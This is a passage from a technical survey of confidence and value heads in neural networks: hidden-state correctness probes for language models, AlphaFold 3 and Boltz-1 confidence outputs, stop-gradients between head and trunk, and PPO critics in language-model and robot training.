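On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the head's AUROC was 0.62 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.70), against 0.66 (0.58 to 0.73) for Gemma as judge. The intervals overlap too much to show which is better. The judge's result may also not hold for other models. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small open models judge their own multiple-choice answers to TruthfulQA, and the AUROC ranged from about 0.36, where the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, to 0.67.

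Alves and Vermeersch also tested the head, without refitting it, on 8,724 questions from six other datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.73 for token probability and for each of the text-only predictors, and it had the highest AUROC on all six datasets. But coverage fell to a third of the earlier figure. Even with a new threshold chosen on these same answers, the system could automate only 20.7% of them at 95% accuracy, and no other method got above 0.4%.

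Some of this drop comes from the harder questions, since Gemma answered only 65% correctly. The scores also shifted by different amounts on different datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the head accepted 94% of the right answers on RelationExtraction but only 21% on TextbookQA. That threshold would send most of the TextbookQA answers to reviewers, and a single Platt correction across all six datasets would not fix this because it keeps the order of the scores. Each dataset supplies a passage with the question, as SQuAD does, so they do not test the head on recall or long reasoning.

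The comparison with text-only predictors may also overstate the advantage of hidden states. Those predictors turned the passage, question and answer into three separate vectors, which makes it hard to check whether the answer fits the passage. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) fine-tuned a stronger text classifier, with 110 million parameters, to predict whether Qwen3.5-9B's answers were correct. When the prompt included a passage, its AUROC on familiar datasets was 0.900, close to the 0.929 of a small network on the hidden states. On two unfamiliar datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the text classifier fell to 0.620 and 0.637, while the hidden-state network got 0.880 and 0.910. Hidden states may therefore add little on familiar questions but a lot on new ones.

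Probes do not always beat token probabilities. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe on the code model Qwen2.5-Coder had an AUROC of 0.677, while the log-probability of the model's own output had an AUROC of 0.703.

### Where in the text to take the score

The choice of position matters a lot for token probabilities. Their AUROC dropped from 0.80 to 0.64 when Alves and Vermeersch averaged over everything the model wrote, including the formatting and the explanation, instead of over the short answer alone. A trained head is less affected because the network can carry information about the answer forward to later tokens.

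*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced this flow in the larger Gemma 3 27B. The prompt showed the model its own answer, then a line break, and only later asked how confident it was. Adding a direction associated with high confidence to the hidden state at the line break raised the stated confidence, and adding the opposite direction lowered it. The same change had no effect one token later, or at the colon just before the answer, where the network predicts the answer's first token. A linear probe explained about 75% of the variation in stated confidence from the hidden state at the line break, but about 20% from the one at the colon. Blocking the line break's access to the answer tokens changed the stated confidence in about 20% of cases. So the network seems to assess an answer once it is complete, before the prompt asks for an assessment.

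Stated confidence is not the same as correctness, but Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in later work on error correction, when the model had to detect its own mistakes. They replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages, and the model could then hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Next, they restored the original hidden state at one position at a time. Restoring the last answer token brought back about 100% of the lost ability, and restoring the line break brought back about 74%. Restoring either of two later positions brought back none, although a probe could still predict the model's verdict from them. A confidence head needs only information it can decode, whether or not the model uses it. This fits the good results Alves and Vermeersch got after a sentence of explanation.

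Text after the first sentence can still make hallucinations harder to detect if the model rambles. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden states at the last generated token with those at the end of the first sentence. The end of the first sentence gave better results, especially for a Llama model that often kept writing until it hit the length limit, repeating itself or contradicting its first answer. The gain was smaller for a Mistral model that usually stopped after one sentence, where the two positions are nearly the same.

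Wang and colleagues also found that the best layer was always in the middle of the network, including on SQuAD. They suggest that the last layers go back to encoding surface details of the wording in order to predict the next token. The final-layer head of Alves and Vermeersch may therefore understate how well a linear head could do on the same model. The best layer differs between models and datasets, but a developer doesn't have to train a head on every layer to find it. Wang and colleagues estimate how many dimensions the hidden states at each layer effectively occupy and choose the layer where this number first clearly peaks. The method needs no graded answers, and it usually picked the best layer or one nearly as good.

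Averaging hidden states over many tokens is another option, and it sometimes makes little difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe for detecting errors with Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.991 at the last token and 0.986 with averaging.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the answer tokens matter by removing one part of the text at a time from their detector's input and retraining the detector. Without the answer tokens, AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.874 to 0.842 when the model answered from memory, and from 0.930 to 0.903 when it had a passage. Removing the question barely lowered AUROC on that dataset. But on PopQA and Natural Questions, when the model had a passage, removing the question lowered AUROC at least as much as removing the answer. A detector without answer tokens still predicted correctness well in every setting, so much of the detector's accuracy must come from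 how hard the question is.

Alves and Vermeersch's head may rely on difficulty in the same way, because it too was trained on only one answer per question. Relying on difficulty is good enough for a gate that handles one answer at a time, but not for choosing the best of several attempts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates these two uses in models that run the same layers repeatedly. Hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, answer length and token confidence, but they could still help tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

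## Image classifiers and AlphaFold 3: blocking the head's gradient

Alves and Vermeersch fitted their head to an already trained model. A developer who trains a network and its confidence head at the same time can put a stop-gradient between them, so that the trunk learns only from the main task.

### Two gradients in one image classifier

Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, started from an existing method called loss prediction. An image classifier turns a picture into a vector, called its representation, and then into a probability for each class. Its loss on a picture is high when it gives the correct class a low probability. In loss prediction, a small extra head takes the same representation and predicts this loss. It works like a confidence head with the sign reversed, although its output is not a probability. The two parts train together on

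total loss = L + (u − L*)²

where L is the classification loss, u is the head's output, and L* is the value of L treated as a fixed number. If L* were not fixed, training could also close the gap by moving L towards u, for instance by making the classifier worse on a picture that the head rated as hard. The older method already ruled this out. But u is computed from the representation, so the gradient of the squared gap still reached the trunk by that route.

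Kirchhof and colleagues trained such a network on ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The two gradients conflicted and the shared trunk got worse. The existing implementation limited the damage by stopping training early, after about 12 passes through the data. Kirchhof and colleagues instead added a stop-gradient between the head and the trunk. Both then trained stably, and the uncertainty scores were best at the end of training, so early stopping was no longer needed.

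They tested the result on kinds of objects the network had not been trained to classify. For each picture, they found the one with the nearest representation and checked whether both showed the same class. The share of correct matches was 0.065 higher than with the old method. The scores' AUROC for predicting wrong matches rose by only 0.021, less than the variation between training runs. So the open gradient seems to have damaged the trunk without measurably helping the head. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stop-gradient, because the new version also used a frozen trunk and a different loss for the head.

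### From 18 days to under two and a half hours

If the head cannot affect the trunk, the two don't need to be trained together. Kirchhof and colleagues froze a trained trunk and classifier and trained only the head. Each training step then needs only an image's representation and label, because the classification loss can be computed from them. They therefore applied the random crops, flips and colour changes for every pass in advance, ran the resulting images through the trunk once, and stored the representations. About seven passes through the much larger ImageNet-21k produced 92 million representations.

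After that, a training step only had to load the stored vectors and update a head with three small layers. Training the head of a large vision transformer took 2 hours and 26 minutes on one GPU, compared with 18 days for the old method. The shorter time excludes the single run that computes the representations, so developers save the most time when they train several heads on the same vectors.

A stop-gradient alone would not allow this, because the stored vectors soon go out of date if the trunk is still learning its main task.

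The final version also drops calibration. Its loss compares two images at a time and pushes the score of the one with the higher classification loss above the other's by at least 0.1. The scores therefore rank the images but are not probabilities. Kirchhof and colleagues accept this because nobody can calibrate a score for an unknown task. Platt scaling on the new task can later convert the scores to probabilities.

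The scores ranked errors better than chance on 11 of 12 new datasets, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.76. On the other dataset, photographs of house numbers, they did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.495. A simple alternative is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. It did about as well, with an average AUROC of 0.648 over the 12 datasets against 0.652 for the head. The head is much smaller than the output layer for 21,000 classes, so it takes less storage to include with a model, but it doesn't seem to add much information.

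The head mostly detects ambiguity in the picture itself. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) cites a finding that people disagree about the class of 29.9% of the pictures in ImageNet-1k. More training cannot remove this ambiguity. The head gave higher scores to pictures that the researchers had blurred or partly covered, but it scored pictures from unfamiliar datasets no higher than its own training pictures, with an AUROC of 0.503 for telling the two apart. This suits Kirchhof and colleagues, who want scores that separate clear pictures from ambiguous ones within a new dataset, but it would be a serious gap in a system that should warn people about unfamiliar inputs.

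### What AlphaFold 3's confidence head predicts

AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the positions of atoms in complexes of proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a large trunk that computes a vector for every token and another for every pair of tokens, where a token is an amino acid, a nucleic acid base or a single atom. A diffusion module then starts from random atom positions and removes noise step by step until it has a complete structure. Different random starts can lead to different structures, much as a language model can give several answers to one question.

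The confidence head takes as input the trunk's vectors and the distances between tokens in one sampled structure. According to *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025), it has four layers of the same type as most of the trunk's, followed by linear outputs. Because its input includes the distances, the head can score two structures of the same complex differently. In this respect it is closer to the head of Alves and Vermeersch than to P(IK).

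*Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* (Zhao, Tram and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the head learns to predict. The head's best-known output is pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test, which gives each atom a score out of 100. The true score is based on how closely the atom's distances to nearby atoms in the predicted structure match the same distances in the experimental one. It is the average of the percentages that agree to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If 40% of the distances agree to within 0.5 ångströms, 60% to within 1, 80% to within 2 and all of them to within 4, the atom scores 70.

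A protein can have good local scores throughout and still be in the wrong place relative to its partner, so the head also predicts errors for pairs of tokens. The predicted aligned error (PAE) for tokens i and j estimates how far j would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were lined up at i. The predicted distance error (PDE) estimates the error in the distance between the two tokens. Another output predicts whether each atom could be located in the experiment.

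The head divides the range of possible values into bins, 50 for pLDDT and 64 for each pairwise error, and is trained with cross-entropy to assign each bin a probability. Calibration means something slightly different here than for a yes-or-no score, namely that the true values for atoms with a pLDDT of 80 should average 80.

### Why training includes a short sampling run

AlphaFold 2, the previous version, produced a full structure at each training step, and its developers trained the confidence outputs on the errors in that structure. AlphaFold 3's diffusion training instead adds noise to the true atom positions at each step and trains the network to recover them, without generating a full structure from scratch. When the noise is small, the result will be close to the truth even for a molecule that the network would get badly wrong from a random start, so errors from these steps would be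 poor labels for the confidence head.

Abramson and colleagues solved this with a short sampling run during training, which they call a mini-rollout. The current network generates a complete structure from noise, using larger steps than normal to save time. The program matches interchangeable parts, such as identical protein chains, to their counterparts in the experimental structure, then measures the errors and uses them as labels. Anthropic also got the labels for P(IK) by sampling answers, but from the model before fine-tuning. AlphaFold 3's labels come from the current weights, so they stay current as the network improves. A small mismatch remains because the structures users see come from the normal, longer run.

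AlphaFold 3's total training loss includes the confidence losses, but Wohlwend and colleagues explain that the model cuts all gradients from the confidence task to the rest of the network, so these losses don't train the trunk. The cut has to cover both the trunk's vectors and the sampled structure, because the weights that produce them are still training. If gradients could flow through the structure, training could lower the confidence loss by making the model generate structures whose errors are easier to predict, even if those structures were no better.

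### How well AlphaFold 3's scores track error

Abramson and colleagues call AlphaFold 3's confidence scores well calibrated. They support this with plots of accuracy against confidence but don't report an overall calibration error. The plots use recently published structures, but the team did not remove complexes similar to those in the training data, so the scores may be less accurate for new kinds of molecules.

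A better test is whether the scores can pick out the best of many structures. Abramson and colleagues ran the model on complexes of an antibody and its target with up to 1,000 random seeds, and kept the structure with the highest confidence at the interface. The chosen structures kept getting more accurate all the way to 1,000 seeds. If the head sometimes gave very high scores to bad structures, it would have picked them more often as the number of candidates grew. The head therefore ranks structures of the same antibody-target complex well enough to be useful in a large search. Other types of molecules did not show such a large gain.

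The head also helps identify false structure that the diffusion module produces. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a plausible-looking one for them, but usually with very low confidence.

Confidence alone does not catch every kind of error. Some molecules exist in mirror-image forms, and AlphaFold 3 occasionally produces the wrong one. In a benchmark of proteins with small molecules, the team divided a structure's ranking score by 100 if it had this fault or if the small molecule overlapped with the protein. Even with that penalty, 4.4% of cases had the mirror-image fault.

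### Boltz-1 trains a second trunk

Boltz-1 is an open-source model based on AlphaFold 3's design. Wohlwend and colleagues, mostly at MIT, trained its structure model first and its confidence model afterwards. The confidence model contains a full copy of the trunk, with 48 main layers instead of the four in AlphaFold 3's head, and starts from the trunk's trained weights. It also receives a summary of the diffusion module's internal vectors from every sampling step. The developers took the idea from reward models for language models, which researchers often build by fine-tuning a pretrained model.

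Like Anthropic's P(IK) model, Boltz-1's confidence model is an altered copy of the network it judges. The original network still generates the structures, so the training labels stay correct, but Boltz-1 has to run a second large network.

Separate training let the team experiment on one part without retraining the other. They report that their changes improved the confidence model, but they tested the changes on smaller models and give no full-size comparison with AlphaFold 3's head, so it is unclear how much the extra 44 layers help.

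High confidence from Boltz-1 does not guarantee a physically possible structure. For each test complex, the team generated five structures and took the one with the highest confidence score. Of these, 57% failed checks for problems such as overlapping atoms and strained bonds. Slightly wrong bond lengths hardly affect the distance measures that the confidence head learns to predict, so training does little to make the head lower its score for them. The team got 97% of the structures to pass by adding physical penalties to sampling, without changing the confidence model.

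Boltz-2, the successor, keeps the same framework and adds a module with two more heads. Zhao and colleagues write that one predicts whether a small molecule binds to a protein and the other predicts how strongly it binds.

### Evidence for training the trunk and head together

In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) compared joint training, in which the head's gradient reaches the trunk, with training only the head on a frozen trunk. They tested two methods that estimate uncertainty in a single pass through the network and concluded that joint training was better on most measures.

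Nearly all of the benefit went to one method, NatPN, which estimates how common a representation is among the training images and treats rare ones as unfamiliar. The table shows its results on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The three rows are plain NatPN and two variants meant to stabilise training. Detection is the AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 pictures from those in five other datasets.

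| NatPN version | Accuracy, joint | Accuracy, frozen | Brier, joint | Brier, frozen | Detection, joint | Detection, frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 71.1% | 72.0% | 0.411 | 0.422 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Normalised representation | 71.6% | 72.0% | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Last layer reset | 71.6% | 71.8% | 0.408 | 0.410 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Joint training made the network much better at detecting unfamiliar pictures and slightly worse at classifying familiar ones. Detection was still unreliable. On photographs of faces, the plain method had an AUROC of only 0.29 after joint training, so it usually rated the faces as more familiar than the CIFAR-100 pictures. Joint training made almost no difference when Charpentier and colleagues used the entropy of the predicted classes to detect unfamiliar pictures, or to the other method, DUE.

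These results don't apply directly to a separate confidence head. In both methods, the head also predicts the class, so its gradient carries the training signal for the main task. Blocking that gradient stops the trunk from learning anything, whereas a trunk with a separate confidence head can still learn from the task when the confidence head's gradient is blocked.

*SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) supports the opposite conclusion. It describes uncertainty heads for networks small enough to run on a microcontroller. Each head predicts the numbers in one layer from those in the layer before, and a large prediction error suggests that something is wrong with the input. Heads added to a finished, frozen network achieved at least 95% of the improvement in monitoring from joint training. They added 2.4% to the training time, compared with 8.3% for joint training.

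The remaining 5% is probably too small to matter. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the method raised the area under the precision-recall curve, the main monitoring measure, from 0.66 to 0.70. If that is the relevant gain, 5% of it is 0.002, well below the standard error of 0.006. Lamaakal and colleagues also report that detaching the target activations from the heads' loss during joint training halved the variation between runs without significantly changing the average result.

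The two findings are compatible, because the heads need different information. A SNAP-UQ head predicts the network's own activity, which is available in any trained network. NatPN needs familiar and unfamiliar pictures to have different representations, and training a trunk to classify only familiar pictures doesn't ensure that. A head that predicts correctness could resemble either one, depending on how much the trunk learns about its own errors from the task loss.

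### What a stop-gradient guarantees

With a stop-gradient in place, two training runs with the same data, random numbers and settings should produce the same trunk whether or not a head is attached. This can fail if the training program scales down all gradients together when their combined size gets too large, as many programs do. A large gradient in the head then also makes the trunk's step smaller, unless the developer limits the two separately.

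The guarantee covers the answers the network generates, but a head can still affect which ones users see. AlphaFold 3's standard procedure generates 25 structures and returns the one with the best score, so a bad head gives users worse structures even though the network is unchanged.

A stop-gradient also doesn't prevent the trunk from losing information. One form of this loss is called feature collapse. Charpentier and colleagues showed it with two groups of points on a plane that had different horizontal positions but the same average height. A network trained to tell the groups apart could map points at very different heights to nearly the same representation. A head on that trunk can't recognise a point at an unusual height, however long it trains.

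Forcing the trunk to keep such information can hurt performance on the main task. In another experiment, a network was trained to recognise grey handwritten digits and then tested on coloured ones. Constraints that made it preserve more of the input lowered its accuracy on the coloured digits. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the representation then included colour, which is irrelevant to identifying the digit. Letting the head's gradient reach the trunk carries a similar risk, and developers of value heads in reinforcement learning must also choose whether to allow it.

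## Value heads in reinforcement learning

A value head predicts the policy's future reward. Training uses this prediction as a baseline. Each answer changes the policy according to its advantage, which in the simplest case is the reward minus the predicted value. A wrong answer, which earns no reward, has an advantage of −0.9 when the predicted value is 0.9, so it changes the policy much more than when the predicted value is 0.1. Researchers call the policy the actor and the network that predicts value the critic. Most of the work below uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

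### When a value is a probability

If the reward comes only at the end, and is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward equals the probability p that the answer is correct, since 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to every point in an answer, so the value of a partial answer is the probability that the policy will finish it correctly. Before the first token, this value is P(IK). At the last token, it is the probability that the finished answer is correct, which Alves and Vermeersch's head estimates.

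PPO usually trains the critic on the squared difference between its prediction and the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the Brier score, so the best prediction is the true probability that the reward is 1. Every token in an answer gets the same label, but an early token occurs in both right and wrong answers, so the best prediction there is between 0 and 1.

Some developers use other reward scales. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, so the value is 2p − 1 and the squared error is four times the Brier score. It converts the value back to a probability, so that −0.4 becomes an estimated success rate of 0.3, and uses this estimate to choose training questions. Once the policy has tried a question, *S3AC* combines the estimate with the observed results.

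The chance of selecting a question depends mainly on 4p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on that question. This is 0.84 when p is 0.3 and 0.19 when p is 0.95. The policy learns little from questions it nearly always or nearly never gets right. With this selection, the best average score of a 35-billion-parameter model rose from 79.0 to 80.5 when the policy answered each question eight times, and from 74.4 to 76.9 when it answered once. This is a practical use of P(IK), although Shen and colleagues call the quantity a value.

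### Discounting and bootstrapping

Many reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, so the value depends on length as well as correctness. With γ = 0.999 and 1,000 tokens to go, an answer certain to be correct has a value of only 0.37. Wang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues avoid this by setting γ to 1. Other terms in the reward can cause the same problem. In their 397-billion-parameter run, Shen and colleagues gave shorter correct answers a higher reward on questions that the policy usually got right, so the critic no longer predicted correctness alone.

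Bootstrapping replaces part of the observed outcome in the training target with the critic's prediction at a later token. This makes the target less noisy, because it depends less on the random tokens still to come, but the target now includes the critic's errors. If a critic predicts a 0.9 chance of success at every token of an answer whose true chance is 0.6, a target based only on the next token's prediction will be 0.9 everywhere except at the end, so the loss will be almost zero even though the critic is overconfident.

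A parameter λ usually sets the mix of outcomes and predictions in the training target, and λ = 1 uses only outcomes. With λ = 0.95, the outcome makes up about 0.6% of the target for a token 100 tokens before the end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes how an earlier method, VC-PPO, dealt with this by using different values of λ for the policy and the critic. Shen and colleagues also use different values, with λ = 1 for the critic, so the critic's loss is still a Brier score up to scale.

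Their policy does use bootstrapped advantages. By their formula, the outcome has a weight of about one half at the start of an answer, and the critic's later predictions make up the rest. A token that leads to text with a high predicted value therefore earns some credit even if the answer is wrong. If the critic overrates a certain kind of text, the policy has some incentive to write it. Later tokens lose credit when the prediction falls, which limits the incentive. With λ = 1 the incentive disappears, because each advantage then depends only on the outcome and the value predicted before the token.

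### Following a single answer

A critic can estimate the difficulty of questions well and still miss the step where an answer goes wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this by sampling many continuations from different points in an answer and comparing the change in success rate with the change in the critic's value. In one example, the policy correctly derived that sin² x = 0 and then wrongly gave x = 0 as the only solution. The estimated success rate fell by 0.992, while the critic's value rose by 0.036. Over many answers, the PPO critic's value moved in the same direction as the success rate 50.3% of the time at the start of training and 45.9% at the end, which is no better than guessing.

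Bayes' rule gives the correct size of each change. The log-odds of success should rise by

log(probability of the token in answers that succeed ÷ probability of the token in answers that fail),

with both probabilities taken from the same partial answer. If the value is 0.5 and the next token is three times as likely in answers that go on to succeed, the odds rise from 1 to 3 and the value to 0.75. Wang and colleagues built a critic that outputs one such change per token and adds them up. On a fixed policy it got the direction right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. Reinforcement learning with the new critic raised maths scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO on two models. It is unclear how such a small improvement in tracking could lead to such large gains, and neither critic would be much use for warning a reader that an answer has just gone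 wrong.

### How a value head falls behind

Unlike a head fitted once, a critic trains on new answers and outcomes in every round, so its labels change along with the policy.

The critic lags behind the policy because it learns from answers sampled before the latest policy update and moves only a small step each time. If the policy is improving, the critic therefore tends to be underconfident. In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) deliberately increased this lag by updating the critic less often than the policy, with more data each time. On video games, predicted values were below the true ones early in training and caught up later. Moon, Lee and Song wanted the low estimates because these seemed to stop the critic from memorising its training data.

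Correctness labels from an early policy can mislead a critic about a later policy's answers. In Shen and colleagues' data, only 5.0% of the initial policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, but after 1,600 training steps, 61.8% were. A critic fitted only to the initial policy could learn that a very long answer is almost certainly wrong, which would be false later in training. Shen and colleagues pretrained their critic on answers from policies of different strengths. Early in training, it was more accurate than a critic pretrained on the initial policy alone, but the difference shrank as the latter learned from new answers.

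Developers can also make the critic learn faster. Shen and colleagues gave it five times the policy's learning rate and two passes over each batch instead of the policy's one. *T1* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a computer terminal, measures the effect with explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for constant predictions and negative for worse ones. In exploratory runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, increasing the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11. For right-or-wrong outcomes and a critic with no overall bias, explained variance equals (resolution − reliability) ÷ uncertainty, where all three terms are components of the Brier score. It therefore falls when either ranking or calibration gets worse.

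### Phasic Policy Gradient

Sharing a trunk lets the policy use features the critic has learned, but the two losses can interfere. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) tries to keep the benefit without the interference. It uses separate networks for the policy and the value, and adds a second value head to the policy network. This auxiliary head is used only to train the policy's trunk, not to compute advantages.

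Training alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the agent plays, PPO updates the policy network, and the value network learns from the rewards. After 32 rounds comes the auxiliary phase, which makes six passes over all the stored data from those rounds. It trains the policy network on

auxiliary loss = ½ (auxiliary value − target)² + β × KL(old policy, new policy).

The gradient of the first term flows through the auxiliary head into the trunk, which learns features that are useful for predicting value. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the action probabilities have moved since the auxiliary phase began. With β = 1, this second term keeps the agent's behaviour nearly constant while its features change. It does not preserve the hidden states, so a probe fitted before the phase could become inaccurate even if the agent still acted the same way.

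Cobbe and colleagues tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. It learned faster than a carefully tuned version of PPO in nearly every game. The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, help to explain why:

- PPO with completely separate networks did worse than PPO with a shared trunk, so the policy benefited from the value features.
- Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance, even with the KL term.
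- One pass over each batch was nearly always enough for the policy, but more passes in the auxiliary phase helped, up to about six. In ordinary PPO, three passes had been best, apparently because the critic needed them.
- A single shared network did almost as well as two if a stop-gradient blocked the value loss during the policy phase and let it through during the auxiliary phase.

The last result is the most relevant to confidence heads. It suggests that a developer can occasionally let the head's gradient into a shared trunk, while holding the policy's outputs steady, and block it the rest of the time. But the value head predicted discounted game scores, and the experiment measured how well the agent played, so it does not show how well calibrated a confidence head trained this way would be.

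### Noise and specialised features

A stop-gradient prevents the head's loss from affecting the policy, but the head still depends on a trunk that the policy's gradient keeps changing. Aitchison and Sweetser (2022), in *DNA*, found that this gradient is very noisy. On three Atari games, they estimated that the ratio of noise to true gradient at the end of training was 220.5 for the policy and 17.5 for the value.

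A toy problem shows how sharing a network can cause harm. One network learned two unrelated curves at once, while more and more noise was added to the labels for the first. Eventually its error on the second curve rose too. This did not happen with two separate networks that had the same total number of parameters. With shallower networks, the joint and separate versions performed the same, so the effect depends on the architecture.

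Their own method, like Phasic Policy Gradient, trains two networks and transfers value features to the policy under a KL term. Phasic Policy Gradient uses stored targets from 32 rounds of data, and they object that these targets mix the values of 32 different policies. Their method instead trains the policy's value head to match the current value network. It outperformed both PPO and Phasic Policy Gradient on a five-game Atari benchmark.

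*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) argues that acting and predicting reward need different information, which is another reason, besides noise, to separate the networks. In the paper's example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent can act well knowing only whether the current part is defective, but it needs to know how many parts are left to predict its future reward. In this simple case of the lost-information failure, a trunk trained only to act could discard the number of parts left, and no value head could then recover it.

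The networks were trained with PPO on Procgen, and the information they encoded was then measured. The table shows how much that information changed when the actor and critic had separate trunks instead of a shared one.

| Information in the hidden vector | Actor | Critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which game level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
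| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

In experiments by Garcin and colleagues, the actor encoded more about future reward even though no value loss reached it. They found that the separate critic influenced the policy through the advantages, so the agent visited states that contained more information about value. The actor did not extract a larger share of the available information. A critic can therefore affect the policy's hidden states even when the two networks share no weights.

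Separate networks also outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters. This contradicts the PPO ablation by Cobbe and colleagues on the same set of games, perhaps because of differences in tuning. Both groups agree that value features can help the policy. Garcin and colleagues attribute the success of Phasic Policy Gradient to its large and varied auxiliary batches, which favour features that apply across levels over level-specific ones.

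### Success heads in a garment-folding robot

*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that folds clothes using a single network, which predicts both the robot's next movements and the probability that the current attempt will succeed. The network has no stop-gradient between the two, so the success head's gradient flows into the shared trunk. To keep that gradient from dominating, Larchenko gave the success loss a weight of 0.05, against 1 for the movement loss. Each loss's share of the gradient depends on how steep the loss is as well as on its weight.

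The robot earns partial rewards for intermediate folds, but loses them again if the attempt fails, so the total is always 1 or 0. The value is therefore

value = probability of success − reward collected so far.

With a 0.7 chance of success and a reward of 0.5 already collected, the value is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The success head is trained with cross-entropy on the outcomes of whole attempts, without bootstrapping.

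Larchenko reports that the head was noisy and overfitted, and that it drifted as training changed the policy. Its predictions became extreme and useless on attempts it had already trained on. The system therefore records each prediction during the attempt, before the network has trained on the outcome, and never recomputes it. As an attempt ages, the system relies less on the recorded predictions and more on whether the attempt did better than usual for that garment.

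Larchenko also subtracted only half of the predicted value when computing advantages. The best fraction is

covariance of actual and predicted remaining reward ÷ variance of predicted remaining reward,

which is the slope of a line fitted to outcomes against predictions. A calibrated value would have a slope of 1. Later estimates from the robot's data ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8, so a difference of 0.10 between two predictions corresponded to a real difference of only 0.04 to 0.08.

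The policy trains up to about 55 times as often on movements with a high advantage as on those with the lowest. A rise in predicted success increases the advantage, so an error in the head could feed back into the policy. The true outcome replaces the prediction at the end of each attempt, which provides some protection against this. Larchenko also reweights the head's loss to undo the selective sampling, because a head trained mostly on good movements would overestimate success.

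The system placed first among 62 teams in the simulated round of a 2026 competition, with a success rate of 79.6%, and second in the final on real robots. A policy can therefore be strong even when the value head's gradient flows into the shared network. But Larchenko ran few controlled comparisons, so nobody knows whether a stop-gradient would have worked better or reduced the drift.

### Shared and separate critics for language models

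Developers of language models often train without a critic, so they don't have to choose whether it shares a network with the policy. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the default is now to sample several answers to each question and use their average reward as the baseline. The main reason is to save memory, since a critic is usually a second full-sized model that doubles the amount needed.

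Separate critics can still be worth the extra time. Compared with a critic-free method, Shen and colleagues' critic raised the average benchmark score from 76.4 to 80.5 on the 35-billion-parameter model and from 85.1 to 87.3 on the 397-billion-parameter model, but each policy step took 27–40% longer.

Their measurements also show how a new head could disrupt a shared trunk. In the first ten updates of the 35-billion-parameter critic, the value head accounted for over 99% of the squared size of the gradient, although it had only 2,048 parameters. With a typical limit of 1 on the combined size of the gradients, training scaled down 99.7% of the critic's updates. Raising the limit to 10 reduced that share to 12.5%. A head with gradients this large could be a problem even behind a stop-gradient if one limit applied to its gradients and the policy's combined.

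A separate critic can be much smaller than the policy. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a single small critic did worse than a full-sized one, but two critics with 1.7 billion parameters each could guide a 14-billion-parameter policy and do better than the usual design when training reused older data. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that generative critics do better in the long run than those with an ordinary value head.

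The most direct comparison of shared and separate trunks comes from *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The team attached a small value head to OpenVLA, a robot model built on a seven-billion-parameter language model. A critic with its own trunk earned similar rewards but trained 35% more slowly and used 81.3 GB of memory instead of 44.4. They ran each version only twice and trained small adapters instead of all the weights, which may have limited interference between policy and value training.

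Interference can be severe in other settings. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) finds that sharing a transformer between actor and critic made training unstable unless the trunk was frozen during critic updates. For the same reason, *ADAPT* (2026), on a navigation robot, shares the trunk but blocks the value head's gradient from reaching it.

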